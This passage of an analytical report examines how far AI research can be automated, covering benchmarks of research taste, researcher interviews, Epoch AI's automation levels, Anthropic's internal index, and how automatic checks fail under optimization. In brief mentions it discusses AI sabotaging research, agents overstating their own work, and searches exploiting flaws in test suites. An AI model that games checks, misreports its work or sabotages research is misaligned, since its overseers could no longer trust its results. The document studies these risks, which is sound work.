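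The comparison with people is less conclusive than the team suggests. Groups of five experts voted on 45 pairs of ideas in language processing and were right on 22 (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Seven pairs is a small difference, and each expert spent only about nine minutes on a pair. Even so, published researchers did no better than chance when judging ideas in their own areas.

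Published papers also give a biased sample of ideas, because researchers rarely publish a method that lost to its baseline. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with a baseline, and it was right about 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Even 63.6% accuracy would be useful if it held up. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for selection, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41 between prediction and outcome. The top-ranked of 100 ideas would then be about one standard deviation better than average, and ranking them would take only some text processing.

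Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got similar results with a much smaller model. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on data from public leaderboards to predict which of two ideas ranked higher. It was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without this training. However, the test ideas came from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas, so the model had already learned which kinds of method did well there.

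On newer leaderboards outside language processing, the trained model fell to 45.7% and GPT-5 to 46.0%. The scoring rule was again strict, so these figures don't mean that the models did worse than guessing. The new set also included closer contests, which probably explains why GPT-5 fell too. But the trained model lost about 31 points and GPT-5 only 15, which suggests that much of what the trained model had learned was specific to the original field. Another version from the same project scored 67.5% on the test set of Wen and colleagues, so some of the learning does transfer.

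These results are the best evidence that a program can learn part of research taste from a checkable signal. It learns how to choose a method for a given goal. Such a predictor might help the team predict whether a shorter attention window will work better than another way of saving compute, but the goal of saving compute comes from its instructions.

### Do highly rated ideas turn out better?

Grant committees and managers usually choose research directions by rating ideas before the work is done. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well such ratings predict the scores of the finished work. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea to carry out. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models. The researchers spent an average of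 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which reviewers scored without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas. Afterwards they scored lower, though with so few projects that difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores also fell more than the human ideas' scores, and this difference was statistically significant. Reviewers who saw only the ideas had often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the papers could see weak results, missing baselines and high computing costs. The researchers had also replaced the human evaluations planned in six of the AI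 ideas with automatic ones, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusion.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so the size of the fall may not apply to current models. The result about the human raters is less likely to be out of date. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas. For the AI ideas' excitement scores, it was −0.32. None of these is reliably different from zero. With only 19 human ideas, the true correlation for that group could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, and disagreement among reviewers would make any real relationship look weaker. The study therefore can't show that ratings in advance are useless, but it gives no evidence that they help.

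If experts are mostly wrong about which untested ideas will succeed, a model that scores perfectly on a benchmark of expert preferences will be wrong about the same ideas. In the shadow evaluations, the reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own but rejected both finished papers, which is very limited evidence of the same problem.

### Training on citations

Citations already exist for millions of papers, so they are cheaper to use than ratings or trial projects. TastyBench, which Baig and colleagues list among earlier attempts to measure taste, uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. Models had to compare the core ideas of 38 reinforcement learning papers and predict which would gain citations faster. The leading models of late 2025 all did poorly.

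Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on citations directly. They made about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited far more than the other. The model reads the title and abstract of each paper, predicts which has more citations, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model on the test pairs from 69.7% to 82.7%. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, which were newer than any in its training data. Training also helped when the papers in a pair shared an author or a topic, so the model hadn't merely learned to recognize famous authors or popular topics.

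These scores are much higher than those on TastyBench, probably because the task is easier. The pairs differ widely in citations, and an abstract usually reports how well the method worked. The model is therefore judging finished research, whereas someone choosing a direction has no results yet. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, so a strong general model already has much of the ability that the training provides.

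Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the trained judge as the reward for a second model that proposes research ideas. The second model writes several ideas in response to a paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. With a judge that had no citation training, the figure was 73.0%. So most of the improvement over 50% came from optimizing for a language model's preferences, and training the judge on citations added the rest.

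Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and the language models that assessed them may share the judge's preferences. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* gives a reason not to rely on such assessments, since even human experts gave high ratings to AI ideas that did poorly in practice. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews by language models focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

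*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) argues that citations arrive late and partly reflect the journal's prestige. It instead trains models on which journal accepted a paper. That signal arrives sooner, but it depends on reviewers, who often disagree. The two NeurIPS committees rejected about half of each other's accepted papers. The approach is also untested outside the social sciences. Both signals favor work that a research community already likes, so a company that trained models on them would get better at finding popular directions but might get worse at finding good ones that its competitors had overlooked.

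### Will models learn taste anyway?

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. It also acknowledges that more compute and data might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

Jokes provide much more feedback to learn from than research directions do, because millions of people can tell within seconds whether an explanation of a joke makes sense. A research direction may take years to prove itself, and the outcome is only a single noisy measure of whether it was a good choice. A sceptic can also point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, even though both are among the best models at long practical tasks. Research taste doesn't seem to improve automatically with other abilities, at least not in a way this small benchmark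 can detect.

But the sceptic has to explain how people acquire taste. A researcher completes perhaps a few dozen projects in a career, far fewer than the 6,000 comparisons that raised GPT-4.1's score from 52% to 77%. Either people learn most of their taste from reading and conversation, much of which a model can also read, or their taste is worse than they think. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, since the experts scored 48.9% on benchmark outcomes and agreed 53% of the time on proposals. If so, models could match human taste without being very good at choosing directions.

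Anthropic also argues that taste matters less than people assume, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But in the same essay it reports that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. Choosing among ideas becomes more valuable when there are many of them and chips are scarce, even if each is only a small improvement.

The evidence so far favours the optimists on narrow choices, such as which step to take next in an investigation or which of two methods is better, because the results come soon enough to learn from. Neither side has much evidence about the choice of goals.

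A larger version of the study by Si and colleagues would help. Models and experts would first rate a set of ideas, and researchers would then carry out all of them, including those rated low. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 between ratings and results would take about 85 ideas. At the rates Si's team paid researchers and reviewers, this would cost about $240,000 before computing, which is less than 3% of the price of the full-size training run described earlier.

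## Which steps do AI researchers themselves expect to be automated?

Most of the machine learning researchers interviewed in three sets of interviews expect AI to take over coding first and coming up with ideas last. Ranking the steps by how easily a program can check them would give roughly the same order, but few of the researchers give that as their reason.

### Engineering before ideas

Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. Three worked or had recently worked at large AI companies, two at open-source projects and one at a start-up; the other two were graduate students. Each described a typical day and said which tasks AI might automate within five years.

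Their work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. "Designing experiments" here includes writing and debugging code, so it is much broader than the design step described earlier. Owen split the first four areas into smaller tasks and summarized the participants' expectations for each.

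| Automation looks | Tasks | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | Writing prototype code, debugging, watching training runs | Coding assistants keep improving, even fixes for simple bugs save time, and the watching is repetitive |
| Unclear | Detailed planning, making code efficient, organizing large runs | Participants disagreed about AI's reasoning and reliability, and training data contains little about running large clusters |
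| Harder | High-level planning, analyzing results | Both need deep reasoning about new situations |

All eight researchers expected automation to centre on implementation over the five years, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two expected agents to write and run whole experiments from a plain description. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. One of the pessimists thought even a 20% to 50% improvement from an assistant was optimistic.

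They also disagreed about how much automation would help. Owen showed them a task that no AI system could do at the time, in which the agent had to replace a model's attention with a sparse version, retrain the model briefly and test it. This is close to the team's project with the shorter attention window. Five of the eight thought that an agent able to do such work would speed up research significantly. One of them said it would do the work that now takes 60% of their time, which by Amdahl's law would make them at most 2.5 times as fast. Another expected it to save hours or days in a project of several months, and argued that researchers need to write new code themselves to understand what it does.

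### Two years later

The five-year forecasts run until 2029, but the predicted order has mostly held up so far. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering for two studies but failed at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions. The pace has been closer to what the two optimists expected. One of them imagined people talking to a model that managed the code and ran the experiments. Karpathy's autoresearch works much like this, at least for small models.

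Debugging isn't fully automated yet, although participants thought it would be easier to automate. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Three of Owen's participants had said that bugs without an error message might be harder than explicit errors. That could explain the failures, but OpenAI's tasks may be difficult for other reasons.

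The clearest miss was efficient code. Participants' views left its prospects unclear, and one thought GPT-4's reasoning was too shallow to design good code for graphics chips. By mid-2026, models could write correct kernels for nearly all of KernelBench's tasks and had sped up some kernels that experts had already tuned. However, the participant was describing a harder problem, which was to find one abstraction that suits both deep learning and the hardware. Owen's category also includes improving data sets. Still, ranking the tasks by how easily a program can score them would have put kernels near the top.

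### Five researchers on full automation

Forethought's interviews, described earlier, can't show which steps AI will take over first, because the interviewers asked the five researchers to assume that AI had already taken over every step. Most named the running time of experiments as the main limit, but their estimates of the speedup from better work at each step varied enormously. The table gives these estimates as multiples of today's speed. The first four columns mostly refer to the experimental part of a project, and the last refers to AI progress as a whole.

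| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better use of people and chips | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 | Less than from no bugs | More than from no bugs | About the same as from no bugs | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "Massively" faster | Little effect | 2.5 to 10 |
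| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 | 3 to 10 |

Some of the spread probably comes from different definitions of "bug". A broad definition includes an experiment that runs perfectly but answers a misguided question, which no test suite would catch.

The researchers also disagreed about the value of choosing experiments better. One argued that many people are already good at it and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought that the value of experiments follows a power law, so a few are worth far more than the rest, and someone better at choosing would run more of those. Both could be right if the most valuable experiments have effects large enough to stand out from the noise.

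There was also a warning that results from small models may not hold for larger ones. For example, training on human ratings works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a team that tested it only on the smaller models might have dropped it.

Respondents were likely to mention compute because the scenario multiplied labour while compute for experiments grew only at its usual rate. Their answers are therefore better evidence about that imagined company than about what limits research now.

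### Twenty-five researchers in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere. Field's August 2026 essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, draws on the same interviews, so the two publications aren't independent evidence.

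Seventeen participants described a path on which AI first gets very good at coding and then becomes able to do research on its own. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder. Of the 21 who gave a clear view of the path, 12 expected continued scaling to be enough. Researchers at the companies mostly took this view, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

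In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report a similar split at a July 2025 expert workshop, where coding was also one of the areas where AI seemed most useful. They doubt that new data will settle the disagreement, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because it would speed up the other risks. They were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One objected that the more concrete a red line is, the less connected it is to the danger. This is the validity problem again, since a benchmark threshold is easy to check but only a proxy for the risk.

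Sceptics of red lines often preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far AI is automating research. Outsiders might otherwise learn little, because half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves. Field claims in an essay that everyone agreed that governments and the public need to know more, and that governments need more capacity to forecast AI progress. The paper reports only that almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency. Field recommends public hearings with company leaders under oath, a government-run benchmark of how long a task AI can complete, and research into verifying international agreements.

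### How often is checking the reason?

None of the three studies asked directly about checkability, so it comes up only where participants raised it themselves. Owen counted some of the obstacles people named, as did Field and colleagues. A dash means the study gives no count.

| Obstacle | Owen, of 8 | Field and colleagues, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling good ideas from bad ("validation") | – | 2 |
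| Reliability | 4 | – |
| Open-ended planning | 4 | – |
| Making use of long contexts | 3 | – |
| Deep reasoning | 2 | – |
| Novelty | 2 | – |
| Knowledge that nobody writes down | 2 | – |
| Researchers' need to know their own code | 2 | – |
| Compute | 3 | 11 |
| Data | – | 5 |

On a literal count, checkability is a rare answer. But some of the other answers depend on it. All four people who raised reliability with Owen made the point that someone has to inspect an unreliable system's work, and that slow inspection could cancel the benefit. Suppose a task takes a person H hours, the AI gets it right with probability p, and inspection takes I hours and always reveals a failure, after which the person does the task from scratch. The average time saved is

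p · H − I

If a task would take a person eight hours and the AI's result takes ten minutes to check, using the AI saves time even if it succeeds only once in 20 attempts. If checking takes six hours, the AI has to succeed more than three-quarters of the time. Quick checking can therefore make up for low reliability, and Owen's summary gives this as a reason why debugging looks easier to automate.

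Failed experiments are especially hard to check. One participant asked what to conclude if an agent tried a method from a paper and reported failure. The method might not work, or the agent might have made a mistake, and finding out which could take as long as rerunning the experiment.

Of the participants in Field and colleagues' paper, a PhD student most clearly based predictions on how easily results can be checked. The student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of pretraining models within one or two years, but doubted that language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can reliably recognize such ideas in advance. The student also expected slower progress in drug discovery, where testing a candidate can take years. Another participant would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models got better at evaluating ideas in fields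 they weren't trained on.

Field makes the argument more directly than most of the interviewees. The essay predicts that AI will improve faster at AI research than in other fields, partly because developers can automatically check code ("it runs or it doesn't"). That is too simple for research code, which can have a silent bug even when a run looks normal.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and interviewed 53 of them, about how they were using Claude. They tended to delegate tasks that were easy to verify, self-contained, boring, or unfamiliar but simple, as well as code whose quality didn't matter much. They kept high-level planning and design decisions that needed "taste". One said they gave throwaway research code straight to Claude. This makes sense if a mistake would only waste an afternoon, but not if it would lead to a false conclusion.

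Some work doesn't fit any of these categories. The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* calls it the "dark matter" of large projects. It argues that companies can speed up research without automating this work, by training models on tasks with clear rewards, such as turning instructions into code and finding bugs. It adds that companies could record what their researchers type and train models to imitate it. Imitation doesn't require an automatic check, so a step could be partly automated this way even if no program can score its results. But the model would copy the researchers' mistakes along with their skill.

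### How much can interviews show?

Eight people could answer unanimously even if many researchers disagreed. If 30% of all researchers disagreed with a statement, a random sample of eight would still contain no dissenter about 6% of the time. None of these samples was random. Forethought thinks its five interviewees best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% agreed to take part. They found some of them by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", which probably raised the share who consider the subject urgent. They also deliberately looked for people with contrary views, which would have lowered that share.

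Employees of AI companies have seen unreleased models and have watched earlier predictions fail, so their confidence may reflect better information. But their employers benefit when investors believe that automated research is near, and people who believe it are more likely to join these companies. Academics face pressures too, and one participant said that raising such scenarios in academic circles risks ridicule. Any of these causes could explain the difference between company and university researchers, and the interviews don't show which ones do.

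People are also unreliable judges of their own work. Anthropic acknowledges METR research in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up. Some people also keep tasks for themselves because they enjoy them, so the tasks people keep are a poor guide to what AI can't do. One Anthropic employee was less likely to use Claude on more exciting tasks.

The interviewers' categories affect the results too. Toner and colleagues count Owen's "designing experiments" as work for scientists rather than engineers, although much of what his participants described under that heading was coding. In Field and colleagues' study, one person developed the themes alone, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. Epoch AI proposes surveying researchers with its detailed task list, which would at least ensure that respondents mean the same work by "experiment design".

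## Do task-by-task ratings of automation follow checkability?

Interviews can only rank broad kinds of work, such as coding or coming up with ideas. With ratings of narrower tasks, we can more closely compare how much of a task AI does with how well a program can check the result. Epoch AI published a list of such tasks in June 2026, and Anthropic has since applied the same rating scale to its staff's work.

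### Epoch AI's list and levels

Economists often track automation with O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks each one involves. The job closest to a researcher at an AI company has 15 tasks. The first, analyzing problems to develop hardware and software solutions, could describe almost everything the team with the shorter attention window does. Epoch AI's list has much narrower tasks, grouped into six categories that follow the research cycle. In the "Run" category, for example, watching training runs and keeping a deployed model stable for its users are separate tasks.

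Epoch AI's rule is to split tasks whose parts could become automatic at different times. This helps in comparing ratings with checkability, because a task that mixed a checkable part with an uncheckable one would get a middling rating that fits neither. Epoch AI also divided tasks more finely where they need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI will do there. But applying the rule requires a forecast, since someone who expects AI to take over all of experiment design at once would see no reason to split it.

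Each task gets a level from 0 to 5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The same work as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
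| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the result |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI's staff assigned the levels by their own judgment of what current AI does, and they acknowledge that this is quite subjective.

The scale describes how people and AI divide the work, not how good the work is. A company could move a task from level 4 to level 5 just by no longer reading the results. A reliable automatic check would justify that move, because it can replace the person who approves the results. Checks matter less at the lower levels, where a task can rise from 1 to 3 because models have become more useful, even if a person still has to read every line.

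### Ten tasks compared

The next table compares the automation level of ten tasks with the best check available for each. Some of the tasks are steps from the small example project. The levels are rough judgments that apply Epoch AI's definitions to the evidence described earlier. They are not Epoch AI's ratings.

| Task | Best available check | Rough level |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | Strong: compare outputs and time it | 4 |
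| Tuning a small model | Strong: one short training run | 4 to 5 |
| Fixing a crash | Strong: the crash recurs or it doesn't | 4 |
| Writing experiment code | Partial: tests miss silent bugs | 4 |
| Watching a large training run | Partial: some faults are obvious, but testing a remedy takes another expensive run | 2 to 3 |
| Deciding whether to scale up a recipe | Valid but very expensive: train the large model | 2 |
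| Reviewing the literature | Weak: a program can confirm that a paper exists, but not that the review covers what matters | 4 |
| Choosing the next experiment | Weak: mostly hindsight | 2 to 3 |
| Interpreting results | Weak: a program can trace numbers but not judge explanations | 2 |
| Choosing a research direction | Very weak: years of waiting for one noisy outcome | 1 |

The two columns mostly agree at the extremes. Karpathy's autoresearch agent tuned a small model overnight without anyone approving its changes, which is level 5 for that narrow task, although Karpathy had chosen the goal and the score. At the other end, the best model on TASTE was barely distinguishable from guessing, and there is no quick way to check whether its preferences were right. Owen's interviewees also expected roughly this order.

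Literature reviews don't fit the pattern. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' surveys of earlier work impressed both reviewers, though no program can check whether a survey is missing an important paper. A person who knows the field can often do so within minutes, so human inspection can do much of the job of an automatic check, at least while there are few surveys. Models can also learn to write surveys by imitating the very large number that people have written.

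Experiment code is rated level 4, which is higher than its check would justify. Agents did all the engineering for the two shadow evaluations, so the rating fairly describes who wrote the code. But a run can look normal even when the attention mask leaks, and the person who approved the code might not have noticed such a leak.

Scaling up a recipe is the opposite case. A full-size run would settle the question, but it costs about $9 million, which the team can't recover if the agent chose badly. Even a company with an excellent agent would probably want a person to approve the run. Watching a large run has some of the same difficulty. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say it relies on rules of thumb and improvised interventions, and that there is little data on how well AI helps with it.

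This comparison is weak evidence for a general rule. Both columns rest on the same judgment, and researchers have mostly tested AI on tasks that a program can score, so a low automation level may partly reflect a lack of evidence. A better test would have one group rate the automation of all sixty-odd tasks and another group, unaware of those ratings, rate the checks. With 60 tasks, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of about 0.28 to 0.67, which excludes zero. That still wouldn't show that checks caused the automation. Code, for example, has both tests and an enormous amount of public training data, and a study would have to separate their effects.

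### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, applies Epoch AI's levels to the company's own research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, Anthropic built the index as follows:

1. It sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
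2. It organized them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, of which 378 are the narrowest kinds of task.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much of it AI did.
4. A separate Claude assigned the levels.

In August 2026, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so more than 64% was at level 3, where a person still makes the decisions. Some headlines obscured people's role. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* uses "drives" instead of the scale's term, "leads", which readers could easily take to mean that people had no part in a quarter of the research.

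However, it isn't clear how closely people supervise work at level 4. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. People can't follow that many agents step by step, so supervision probably often means reviewing finished work. If so, the value of a level 4 rating depends on how easily a person can find faults in that work.

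The index shows nothing at level 5, but that could be the case even if automation followed checkability exactly. As Mint describes Anthropic's standard, an AI at level 5 would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. That involves many more steps than the overnight tuning in autoresearch. Even with a perfect automatic check, kernel rewriting would stay at level 4 as long as an engineer picked which kernel to rewrite.

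### Can Claude rate Claude?

Using Claude as the judge raises the question of how far its errors could explain the result. Suppose the judge wrongly moves a share *a* of the lower tasks up to level 4, and wrongly moves a share *b* of the level 4 tasks down. If the true share at level 4 is t, the index will show

t · (1 − b) + (1 − t) · a

If both error rates were 10%, a reading of 26% would mean a true share of 20%. But the February reading would then have been at least 10%, and it was under 1%. Random errors therefore can't explain much of the rise, assuming that Anthropic rated both months in the same way and that the judge was equally likely to make mistakes in both.

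A bias that grew over the period is harder to rule out. By August, Claude had presumably written more of the records that the judge read, and an agent's account of its own work may overstate what it did. Lee and colleagues found such overstatements in many AI-written papers. Anthropic could measure the bias by having people rate a random sample of the tasks. A sample of 300 would be enough to estimate the share at level 4 to within about 5 percentage points.

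In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over half of its successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks had needed human intervention. By Epoch AI's definitions, the tasks that needed intervention were at level 4 at best. The figure leaves out failed tasks. If agents succeeded on 60% of all such tasks, for example, they finished fewer than 30% without help. Recording whether someone intervened is easier than assigning a level, but a count of interventions treats answering a one-line question the same as rewriting the whole experiment.

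### What a share of tasks hides

A share depends on how much each task counts. Suppose the team's project takes 120 hours of human work before anyone uses AI:

| Task | Hours before AI | Hours once AI leads the last three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 5 | 5 |
| Proposing the architecture | 10 | 10 |
| Designing the experiment | 10 | 10 |
| Interpreting the result | 25 | 25 |
| Writing and debugging code | 40 | 4 |
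| Speeding up kernels | 20 | 2 |
| Tuning hyperparameters | 10 | 1 |

AI now leads three of the seven tasks, or 43%. Weighted by the hours people used to spend on each task, it leads 58% of the work. Weighted by current hours, it leads only 12%, because people now spend little time on those tasks. All three figures are correct. An index weighted by current hours could fall while automation spreads. The example also leaves out importance. Choosing the question takes only 5 hours, but a bad choice would waste the other 115 hours.

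An earlier Anthropic report on how people use Claude across the economy addresses some of this by weighting each task by its importance within the job and by Claude's success rate. With the old hours as weights and success rates of 90% for code, 80% for kernels and 95% for tuning, Claude's share of the team's job would be 51% instead of 58%. Success rates are much easier to measure for kernels than for interpreting results, so such an index would be least reliable where checks are weakest.

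New tasks can also change the share. Suppose AI leads 10 of a company's 100 tasks. Small side analyses then become so easy to run that staff request 22 kinds nobody bothered with before, all led by AI. The share rises from 10% to 26%, although the original 100 tasks are done exactly as before. A fixed list of tasks avoids this problem but gradually goes out of date. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest that people may move towards verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly. That work would hardly appear in a list made before agents ran many experiments.

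Some tasks may disappear. Epoch AI's example is a memo that summarizes key results, which AI systems might not need if they have other ways to inform each other. Memo writing could then stay at level 2 for years without delaying full automation. A forecast of full automation therefore depends on which of the remaining tasks are necessary for the research.

Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that this research could plausibly be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. How reasonable this is depends on why the other 74% isn't yet at level 4.

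Suppose that tasks differ in difficulty along a bell curve and that Claude gets better at all of them at a steady rate. The rise from 1% to 26% is then a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations, and another shift of that size over the next six months would bring the share to about 85%. If instead about a quarter of the tasks have good checks and the rest need a person to judge the result, the share could rise just as fast to 26% and stay there. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which case is right. The large amount of work at level 3 is evidence for the bell curve, since most tasks are only one level away, but the last level may be where the lack of a check matters. Rating each kind of task for both automation and how well it can be checked would be much more informative than another total.

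### Other ways to measure automation

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, on the grounds that no single one tracks automation or its effects perfectly.

| Source of data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; a comparison of people, AI and mixed teams; whether oversight would catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed score |
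| Surveys | Staff's reports of AI use and speedup; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-made work, by how closely people oversaw it; incidents in which AI subverted research |
| Company data | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; compute by activity; compute as a share of research spending; what AI may do with and without approval |

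The defect rate is the most useful of these for judging level 4 work, because it measures what happened after somebody approved it. If lightly reviewed analyses contained no more errors than carefully reviewed ones, a company would have some justification for reviewing less. People probably review risky work more carefully, though, so a fair comparison would assign the amount of review at random. The defect rate also omits any silent bugs that nobody finds.

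Records of how researchers spend their time would show whether checking is replacing other work. A company can collect these records automatically, although researchers may object to the loss of privacy. The share of spending that goes to compute is much easier to report but harder to interpret. If a company spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff, compute's share is 75%. If the company doubles its compute spending, the share rises to 86%, even if no task has become more automated.

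Chan and colleagues also warn that AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. If automation followed checkability this closely, safety should make up a smaller share of AI-driven research than of all research. Anthropic's figures for one week in July, reported by Mint, instead show safety taking about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research and development, but about 6% of the compute for all AI research and development. This may only be because large training runs for capabilities use a lot of compute and mostly fall outside the AI-driven part. Some safety problems also have a clear score, such as the one on which Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model.

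Surveys are the easiest evidence to collect and probably the least reliable. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence too, because people answered with little effort and one person's speedup isn't the same as the whole company's.

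METR tried to measure the effect on progress directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They attribute most of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty.

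Level 4 work alone could hardly account for a doubling. If the 26% were a share of working time and AI did all of it instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 1.35 times. Much of the rest presumably comes from level 3, where people and AI work together, and from causes other than AI. In the assessment quoted by thezvi, staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and less by working on its own. AI help with a task can therefore speed up research considerably long before anyone has an automatic check for that task.

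The estimate of progress also depends on checkability. METR used an index of benchmark scores and, Infobae reports, warned that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to verify and so may exaggerate the real improvement. If models had improved twice as fast at writing kernels but no faster at choosing experiments, an index made up of tasks like writing kernels would still show improvement at twice the rate. METR's researchers also had other evidence, including the interviews, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who defends the redactions as a way to avoid giving other companies a road map but concedes that they make METR's work harder to check.

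## Do automatic checks hold up when a strong model optimizes against them?

A check can be good enough for work that people do and still fail when a search or a capable model produces the work. Suppose a test suite accepts all correct code and 1% of faulty code. If engineers write the code and get it right 80% of the time, only about 1 in 400 of the accepted pieces is faulty. Now suppose an agent tries thousands of changes, of which 1 in 1,000 is a real improvement. For each real improvement, the suite also accepts about ten bad changes, so about 91% of what it accepts is bad. The suite still accepts 1% of bad candidates, but they now make up 99.9% of what it tests, up from 20%.

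### Random and exploitable errors

How much optimizing against a check matters depends on the kind of error the check makes. A random error would probably not recur if the check ran again. An exploitable error comes from a flaw that gives the same wrong verdict to every candidate with a certain feature. For example, a test wrongly passes any kernel that is correct only on the inputs the test uses.

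Repeating the check removes random errors quickly. In the example, if the errors are independent, a second run on the accepted changes cuts the false share from 91% to 9%, and a third cuts it to 0.1%. But if half of the wrongly accepted changes benefit from the same flaw in the check, that half will pass every time, and repeating the check can't bring the false share below 83%.

A search that keeps the best score also favours the errors that improve the score most. The misplaced index described earlier, which let the model see the next token at one position in 128, made a useless architecture appear to need 855 chip-hours instead of 1,000. The shorter attention window really does reduce the figure to 800, so the search would still choose it over that error. But under the same assumptions, a bug that leaked the next token at one position in 64 would make the useless architecture appear to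 need only 730, and the search would choose that instead.

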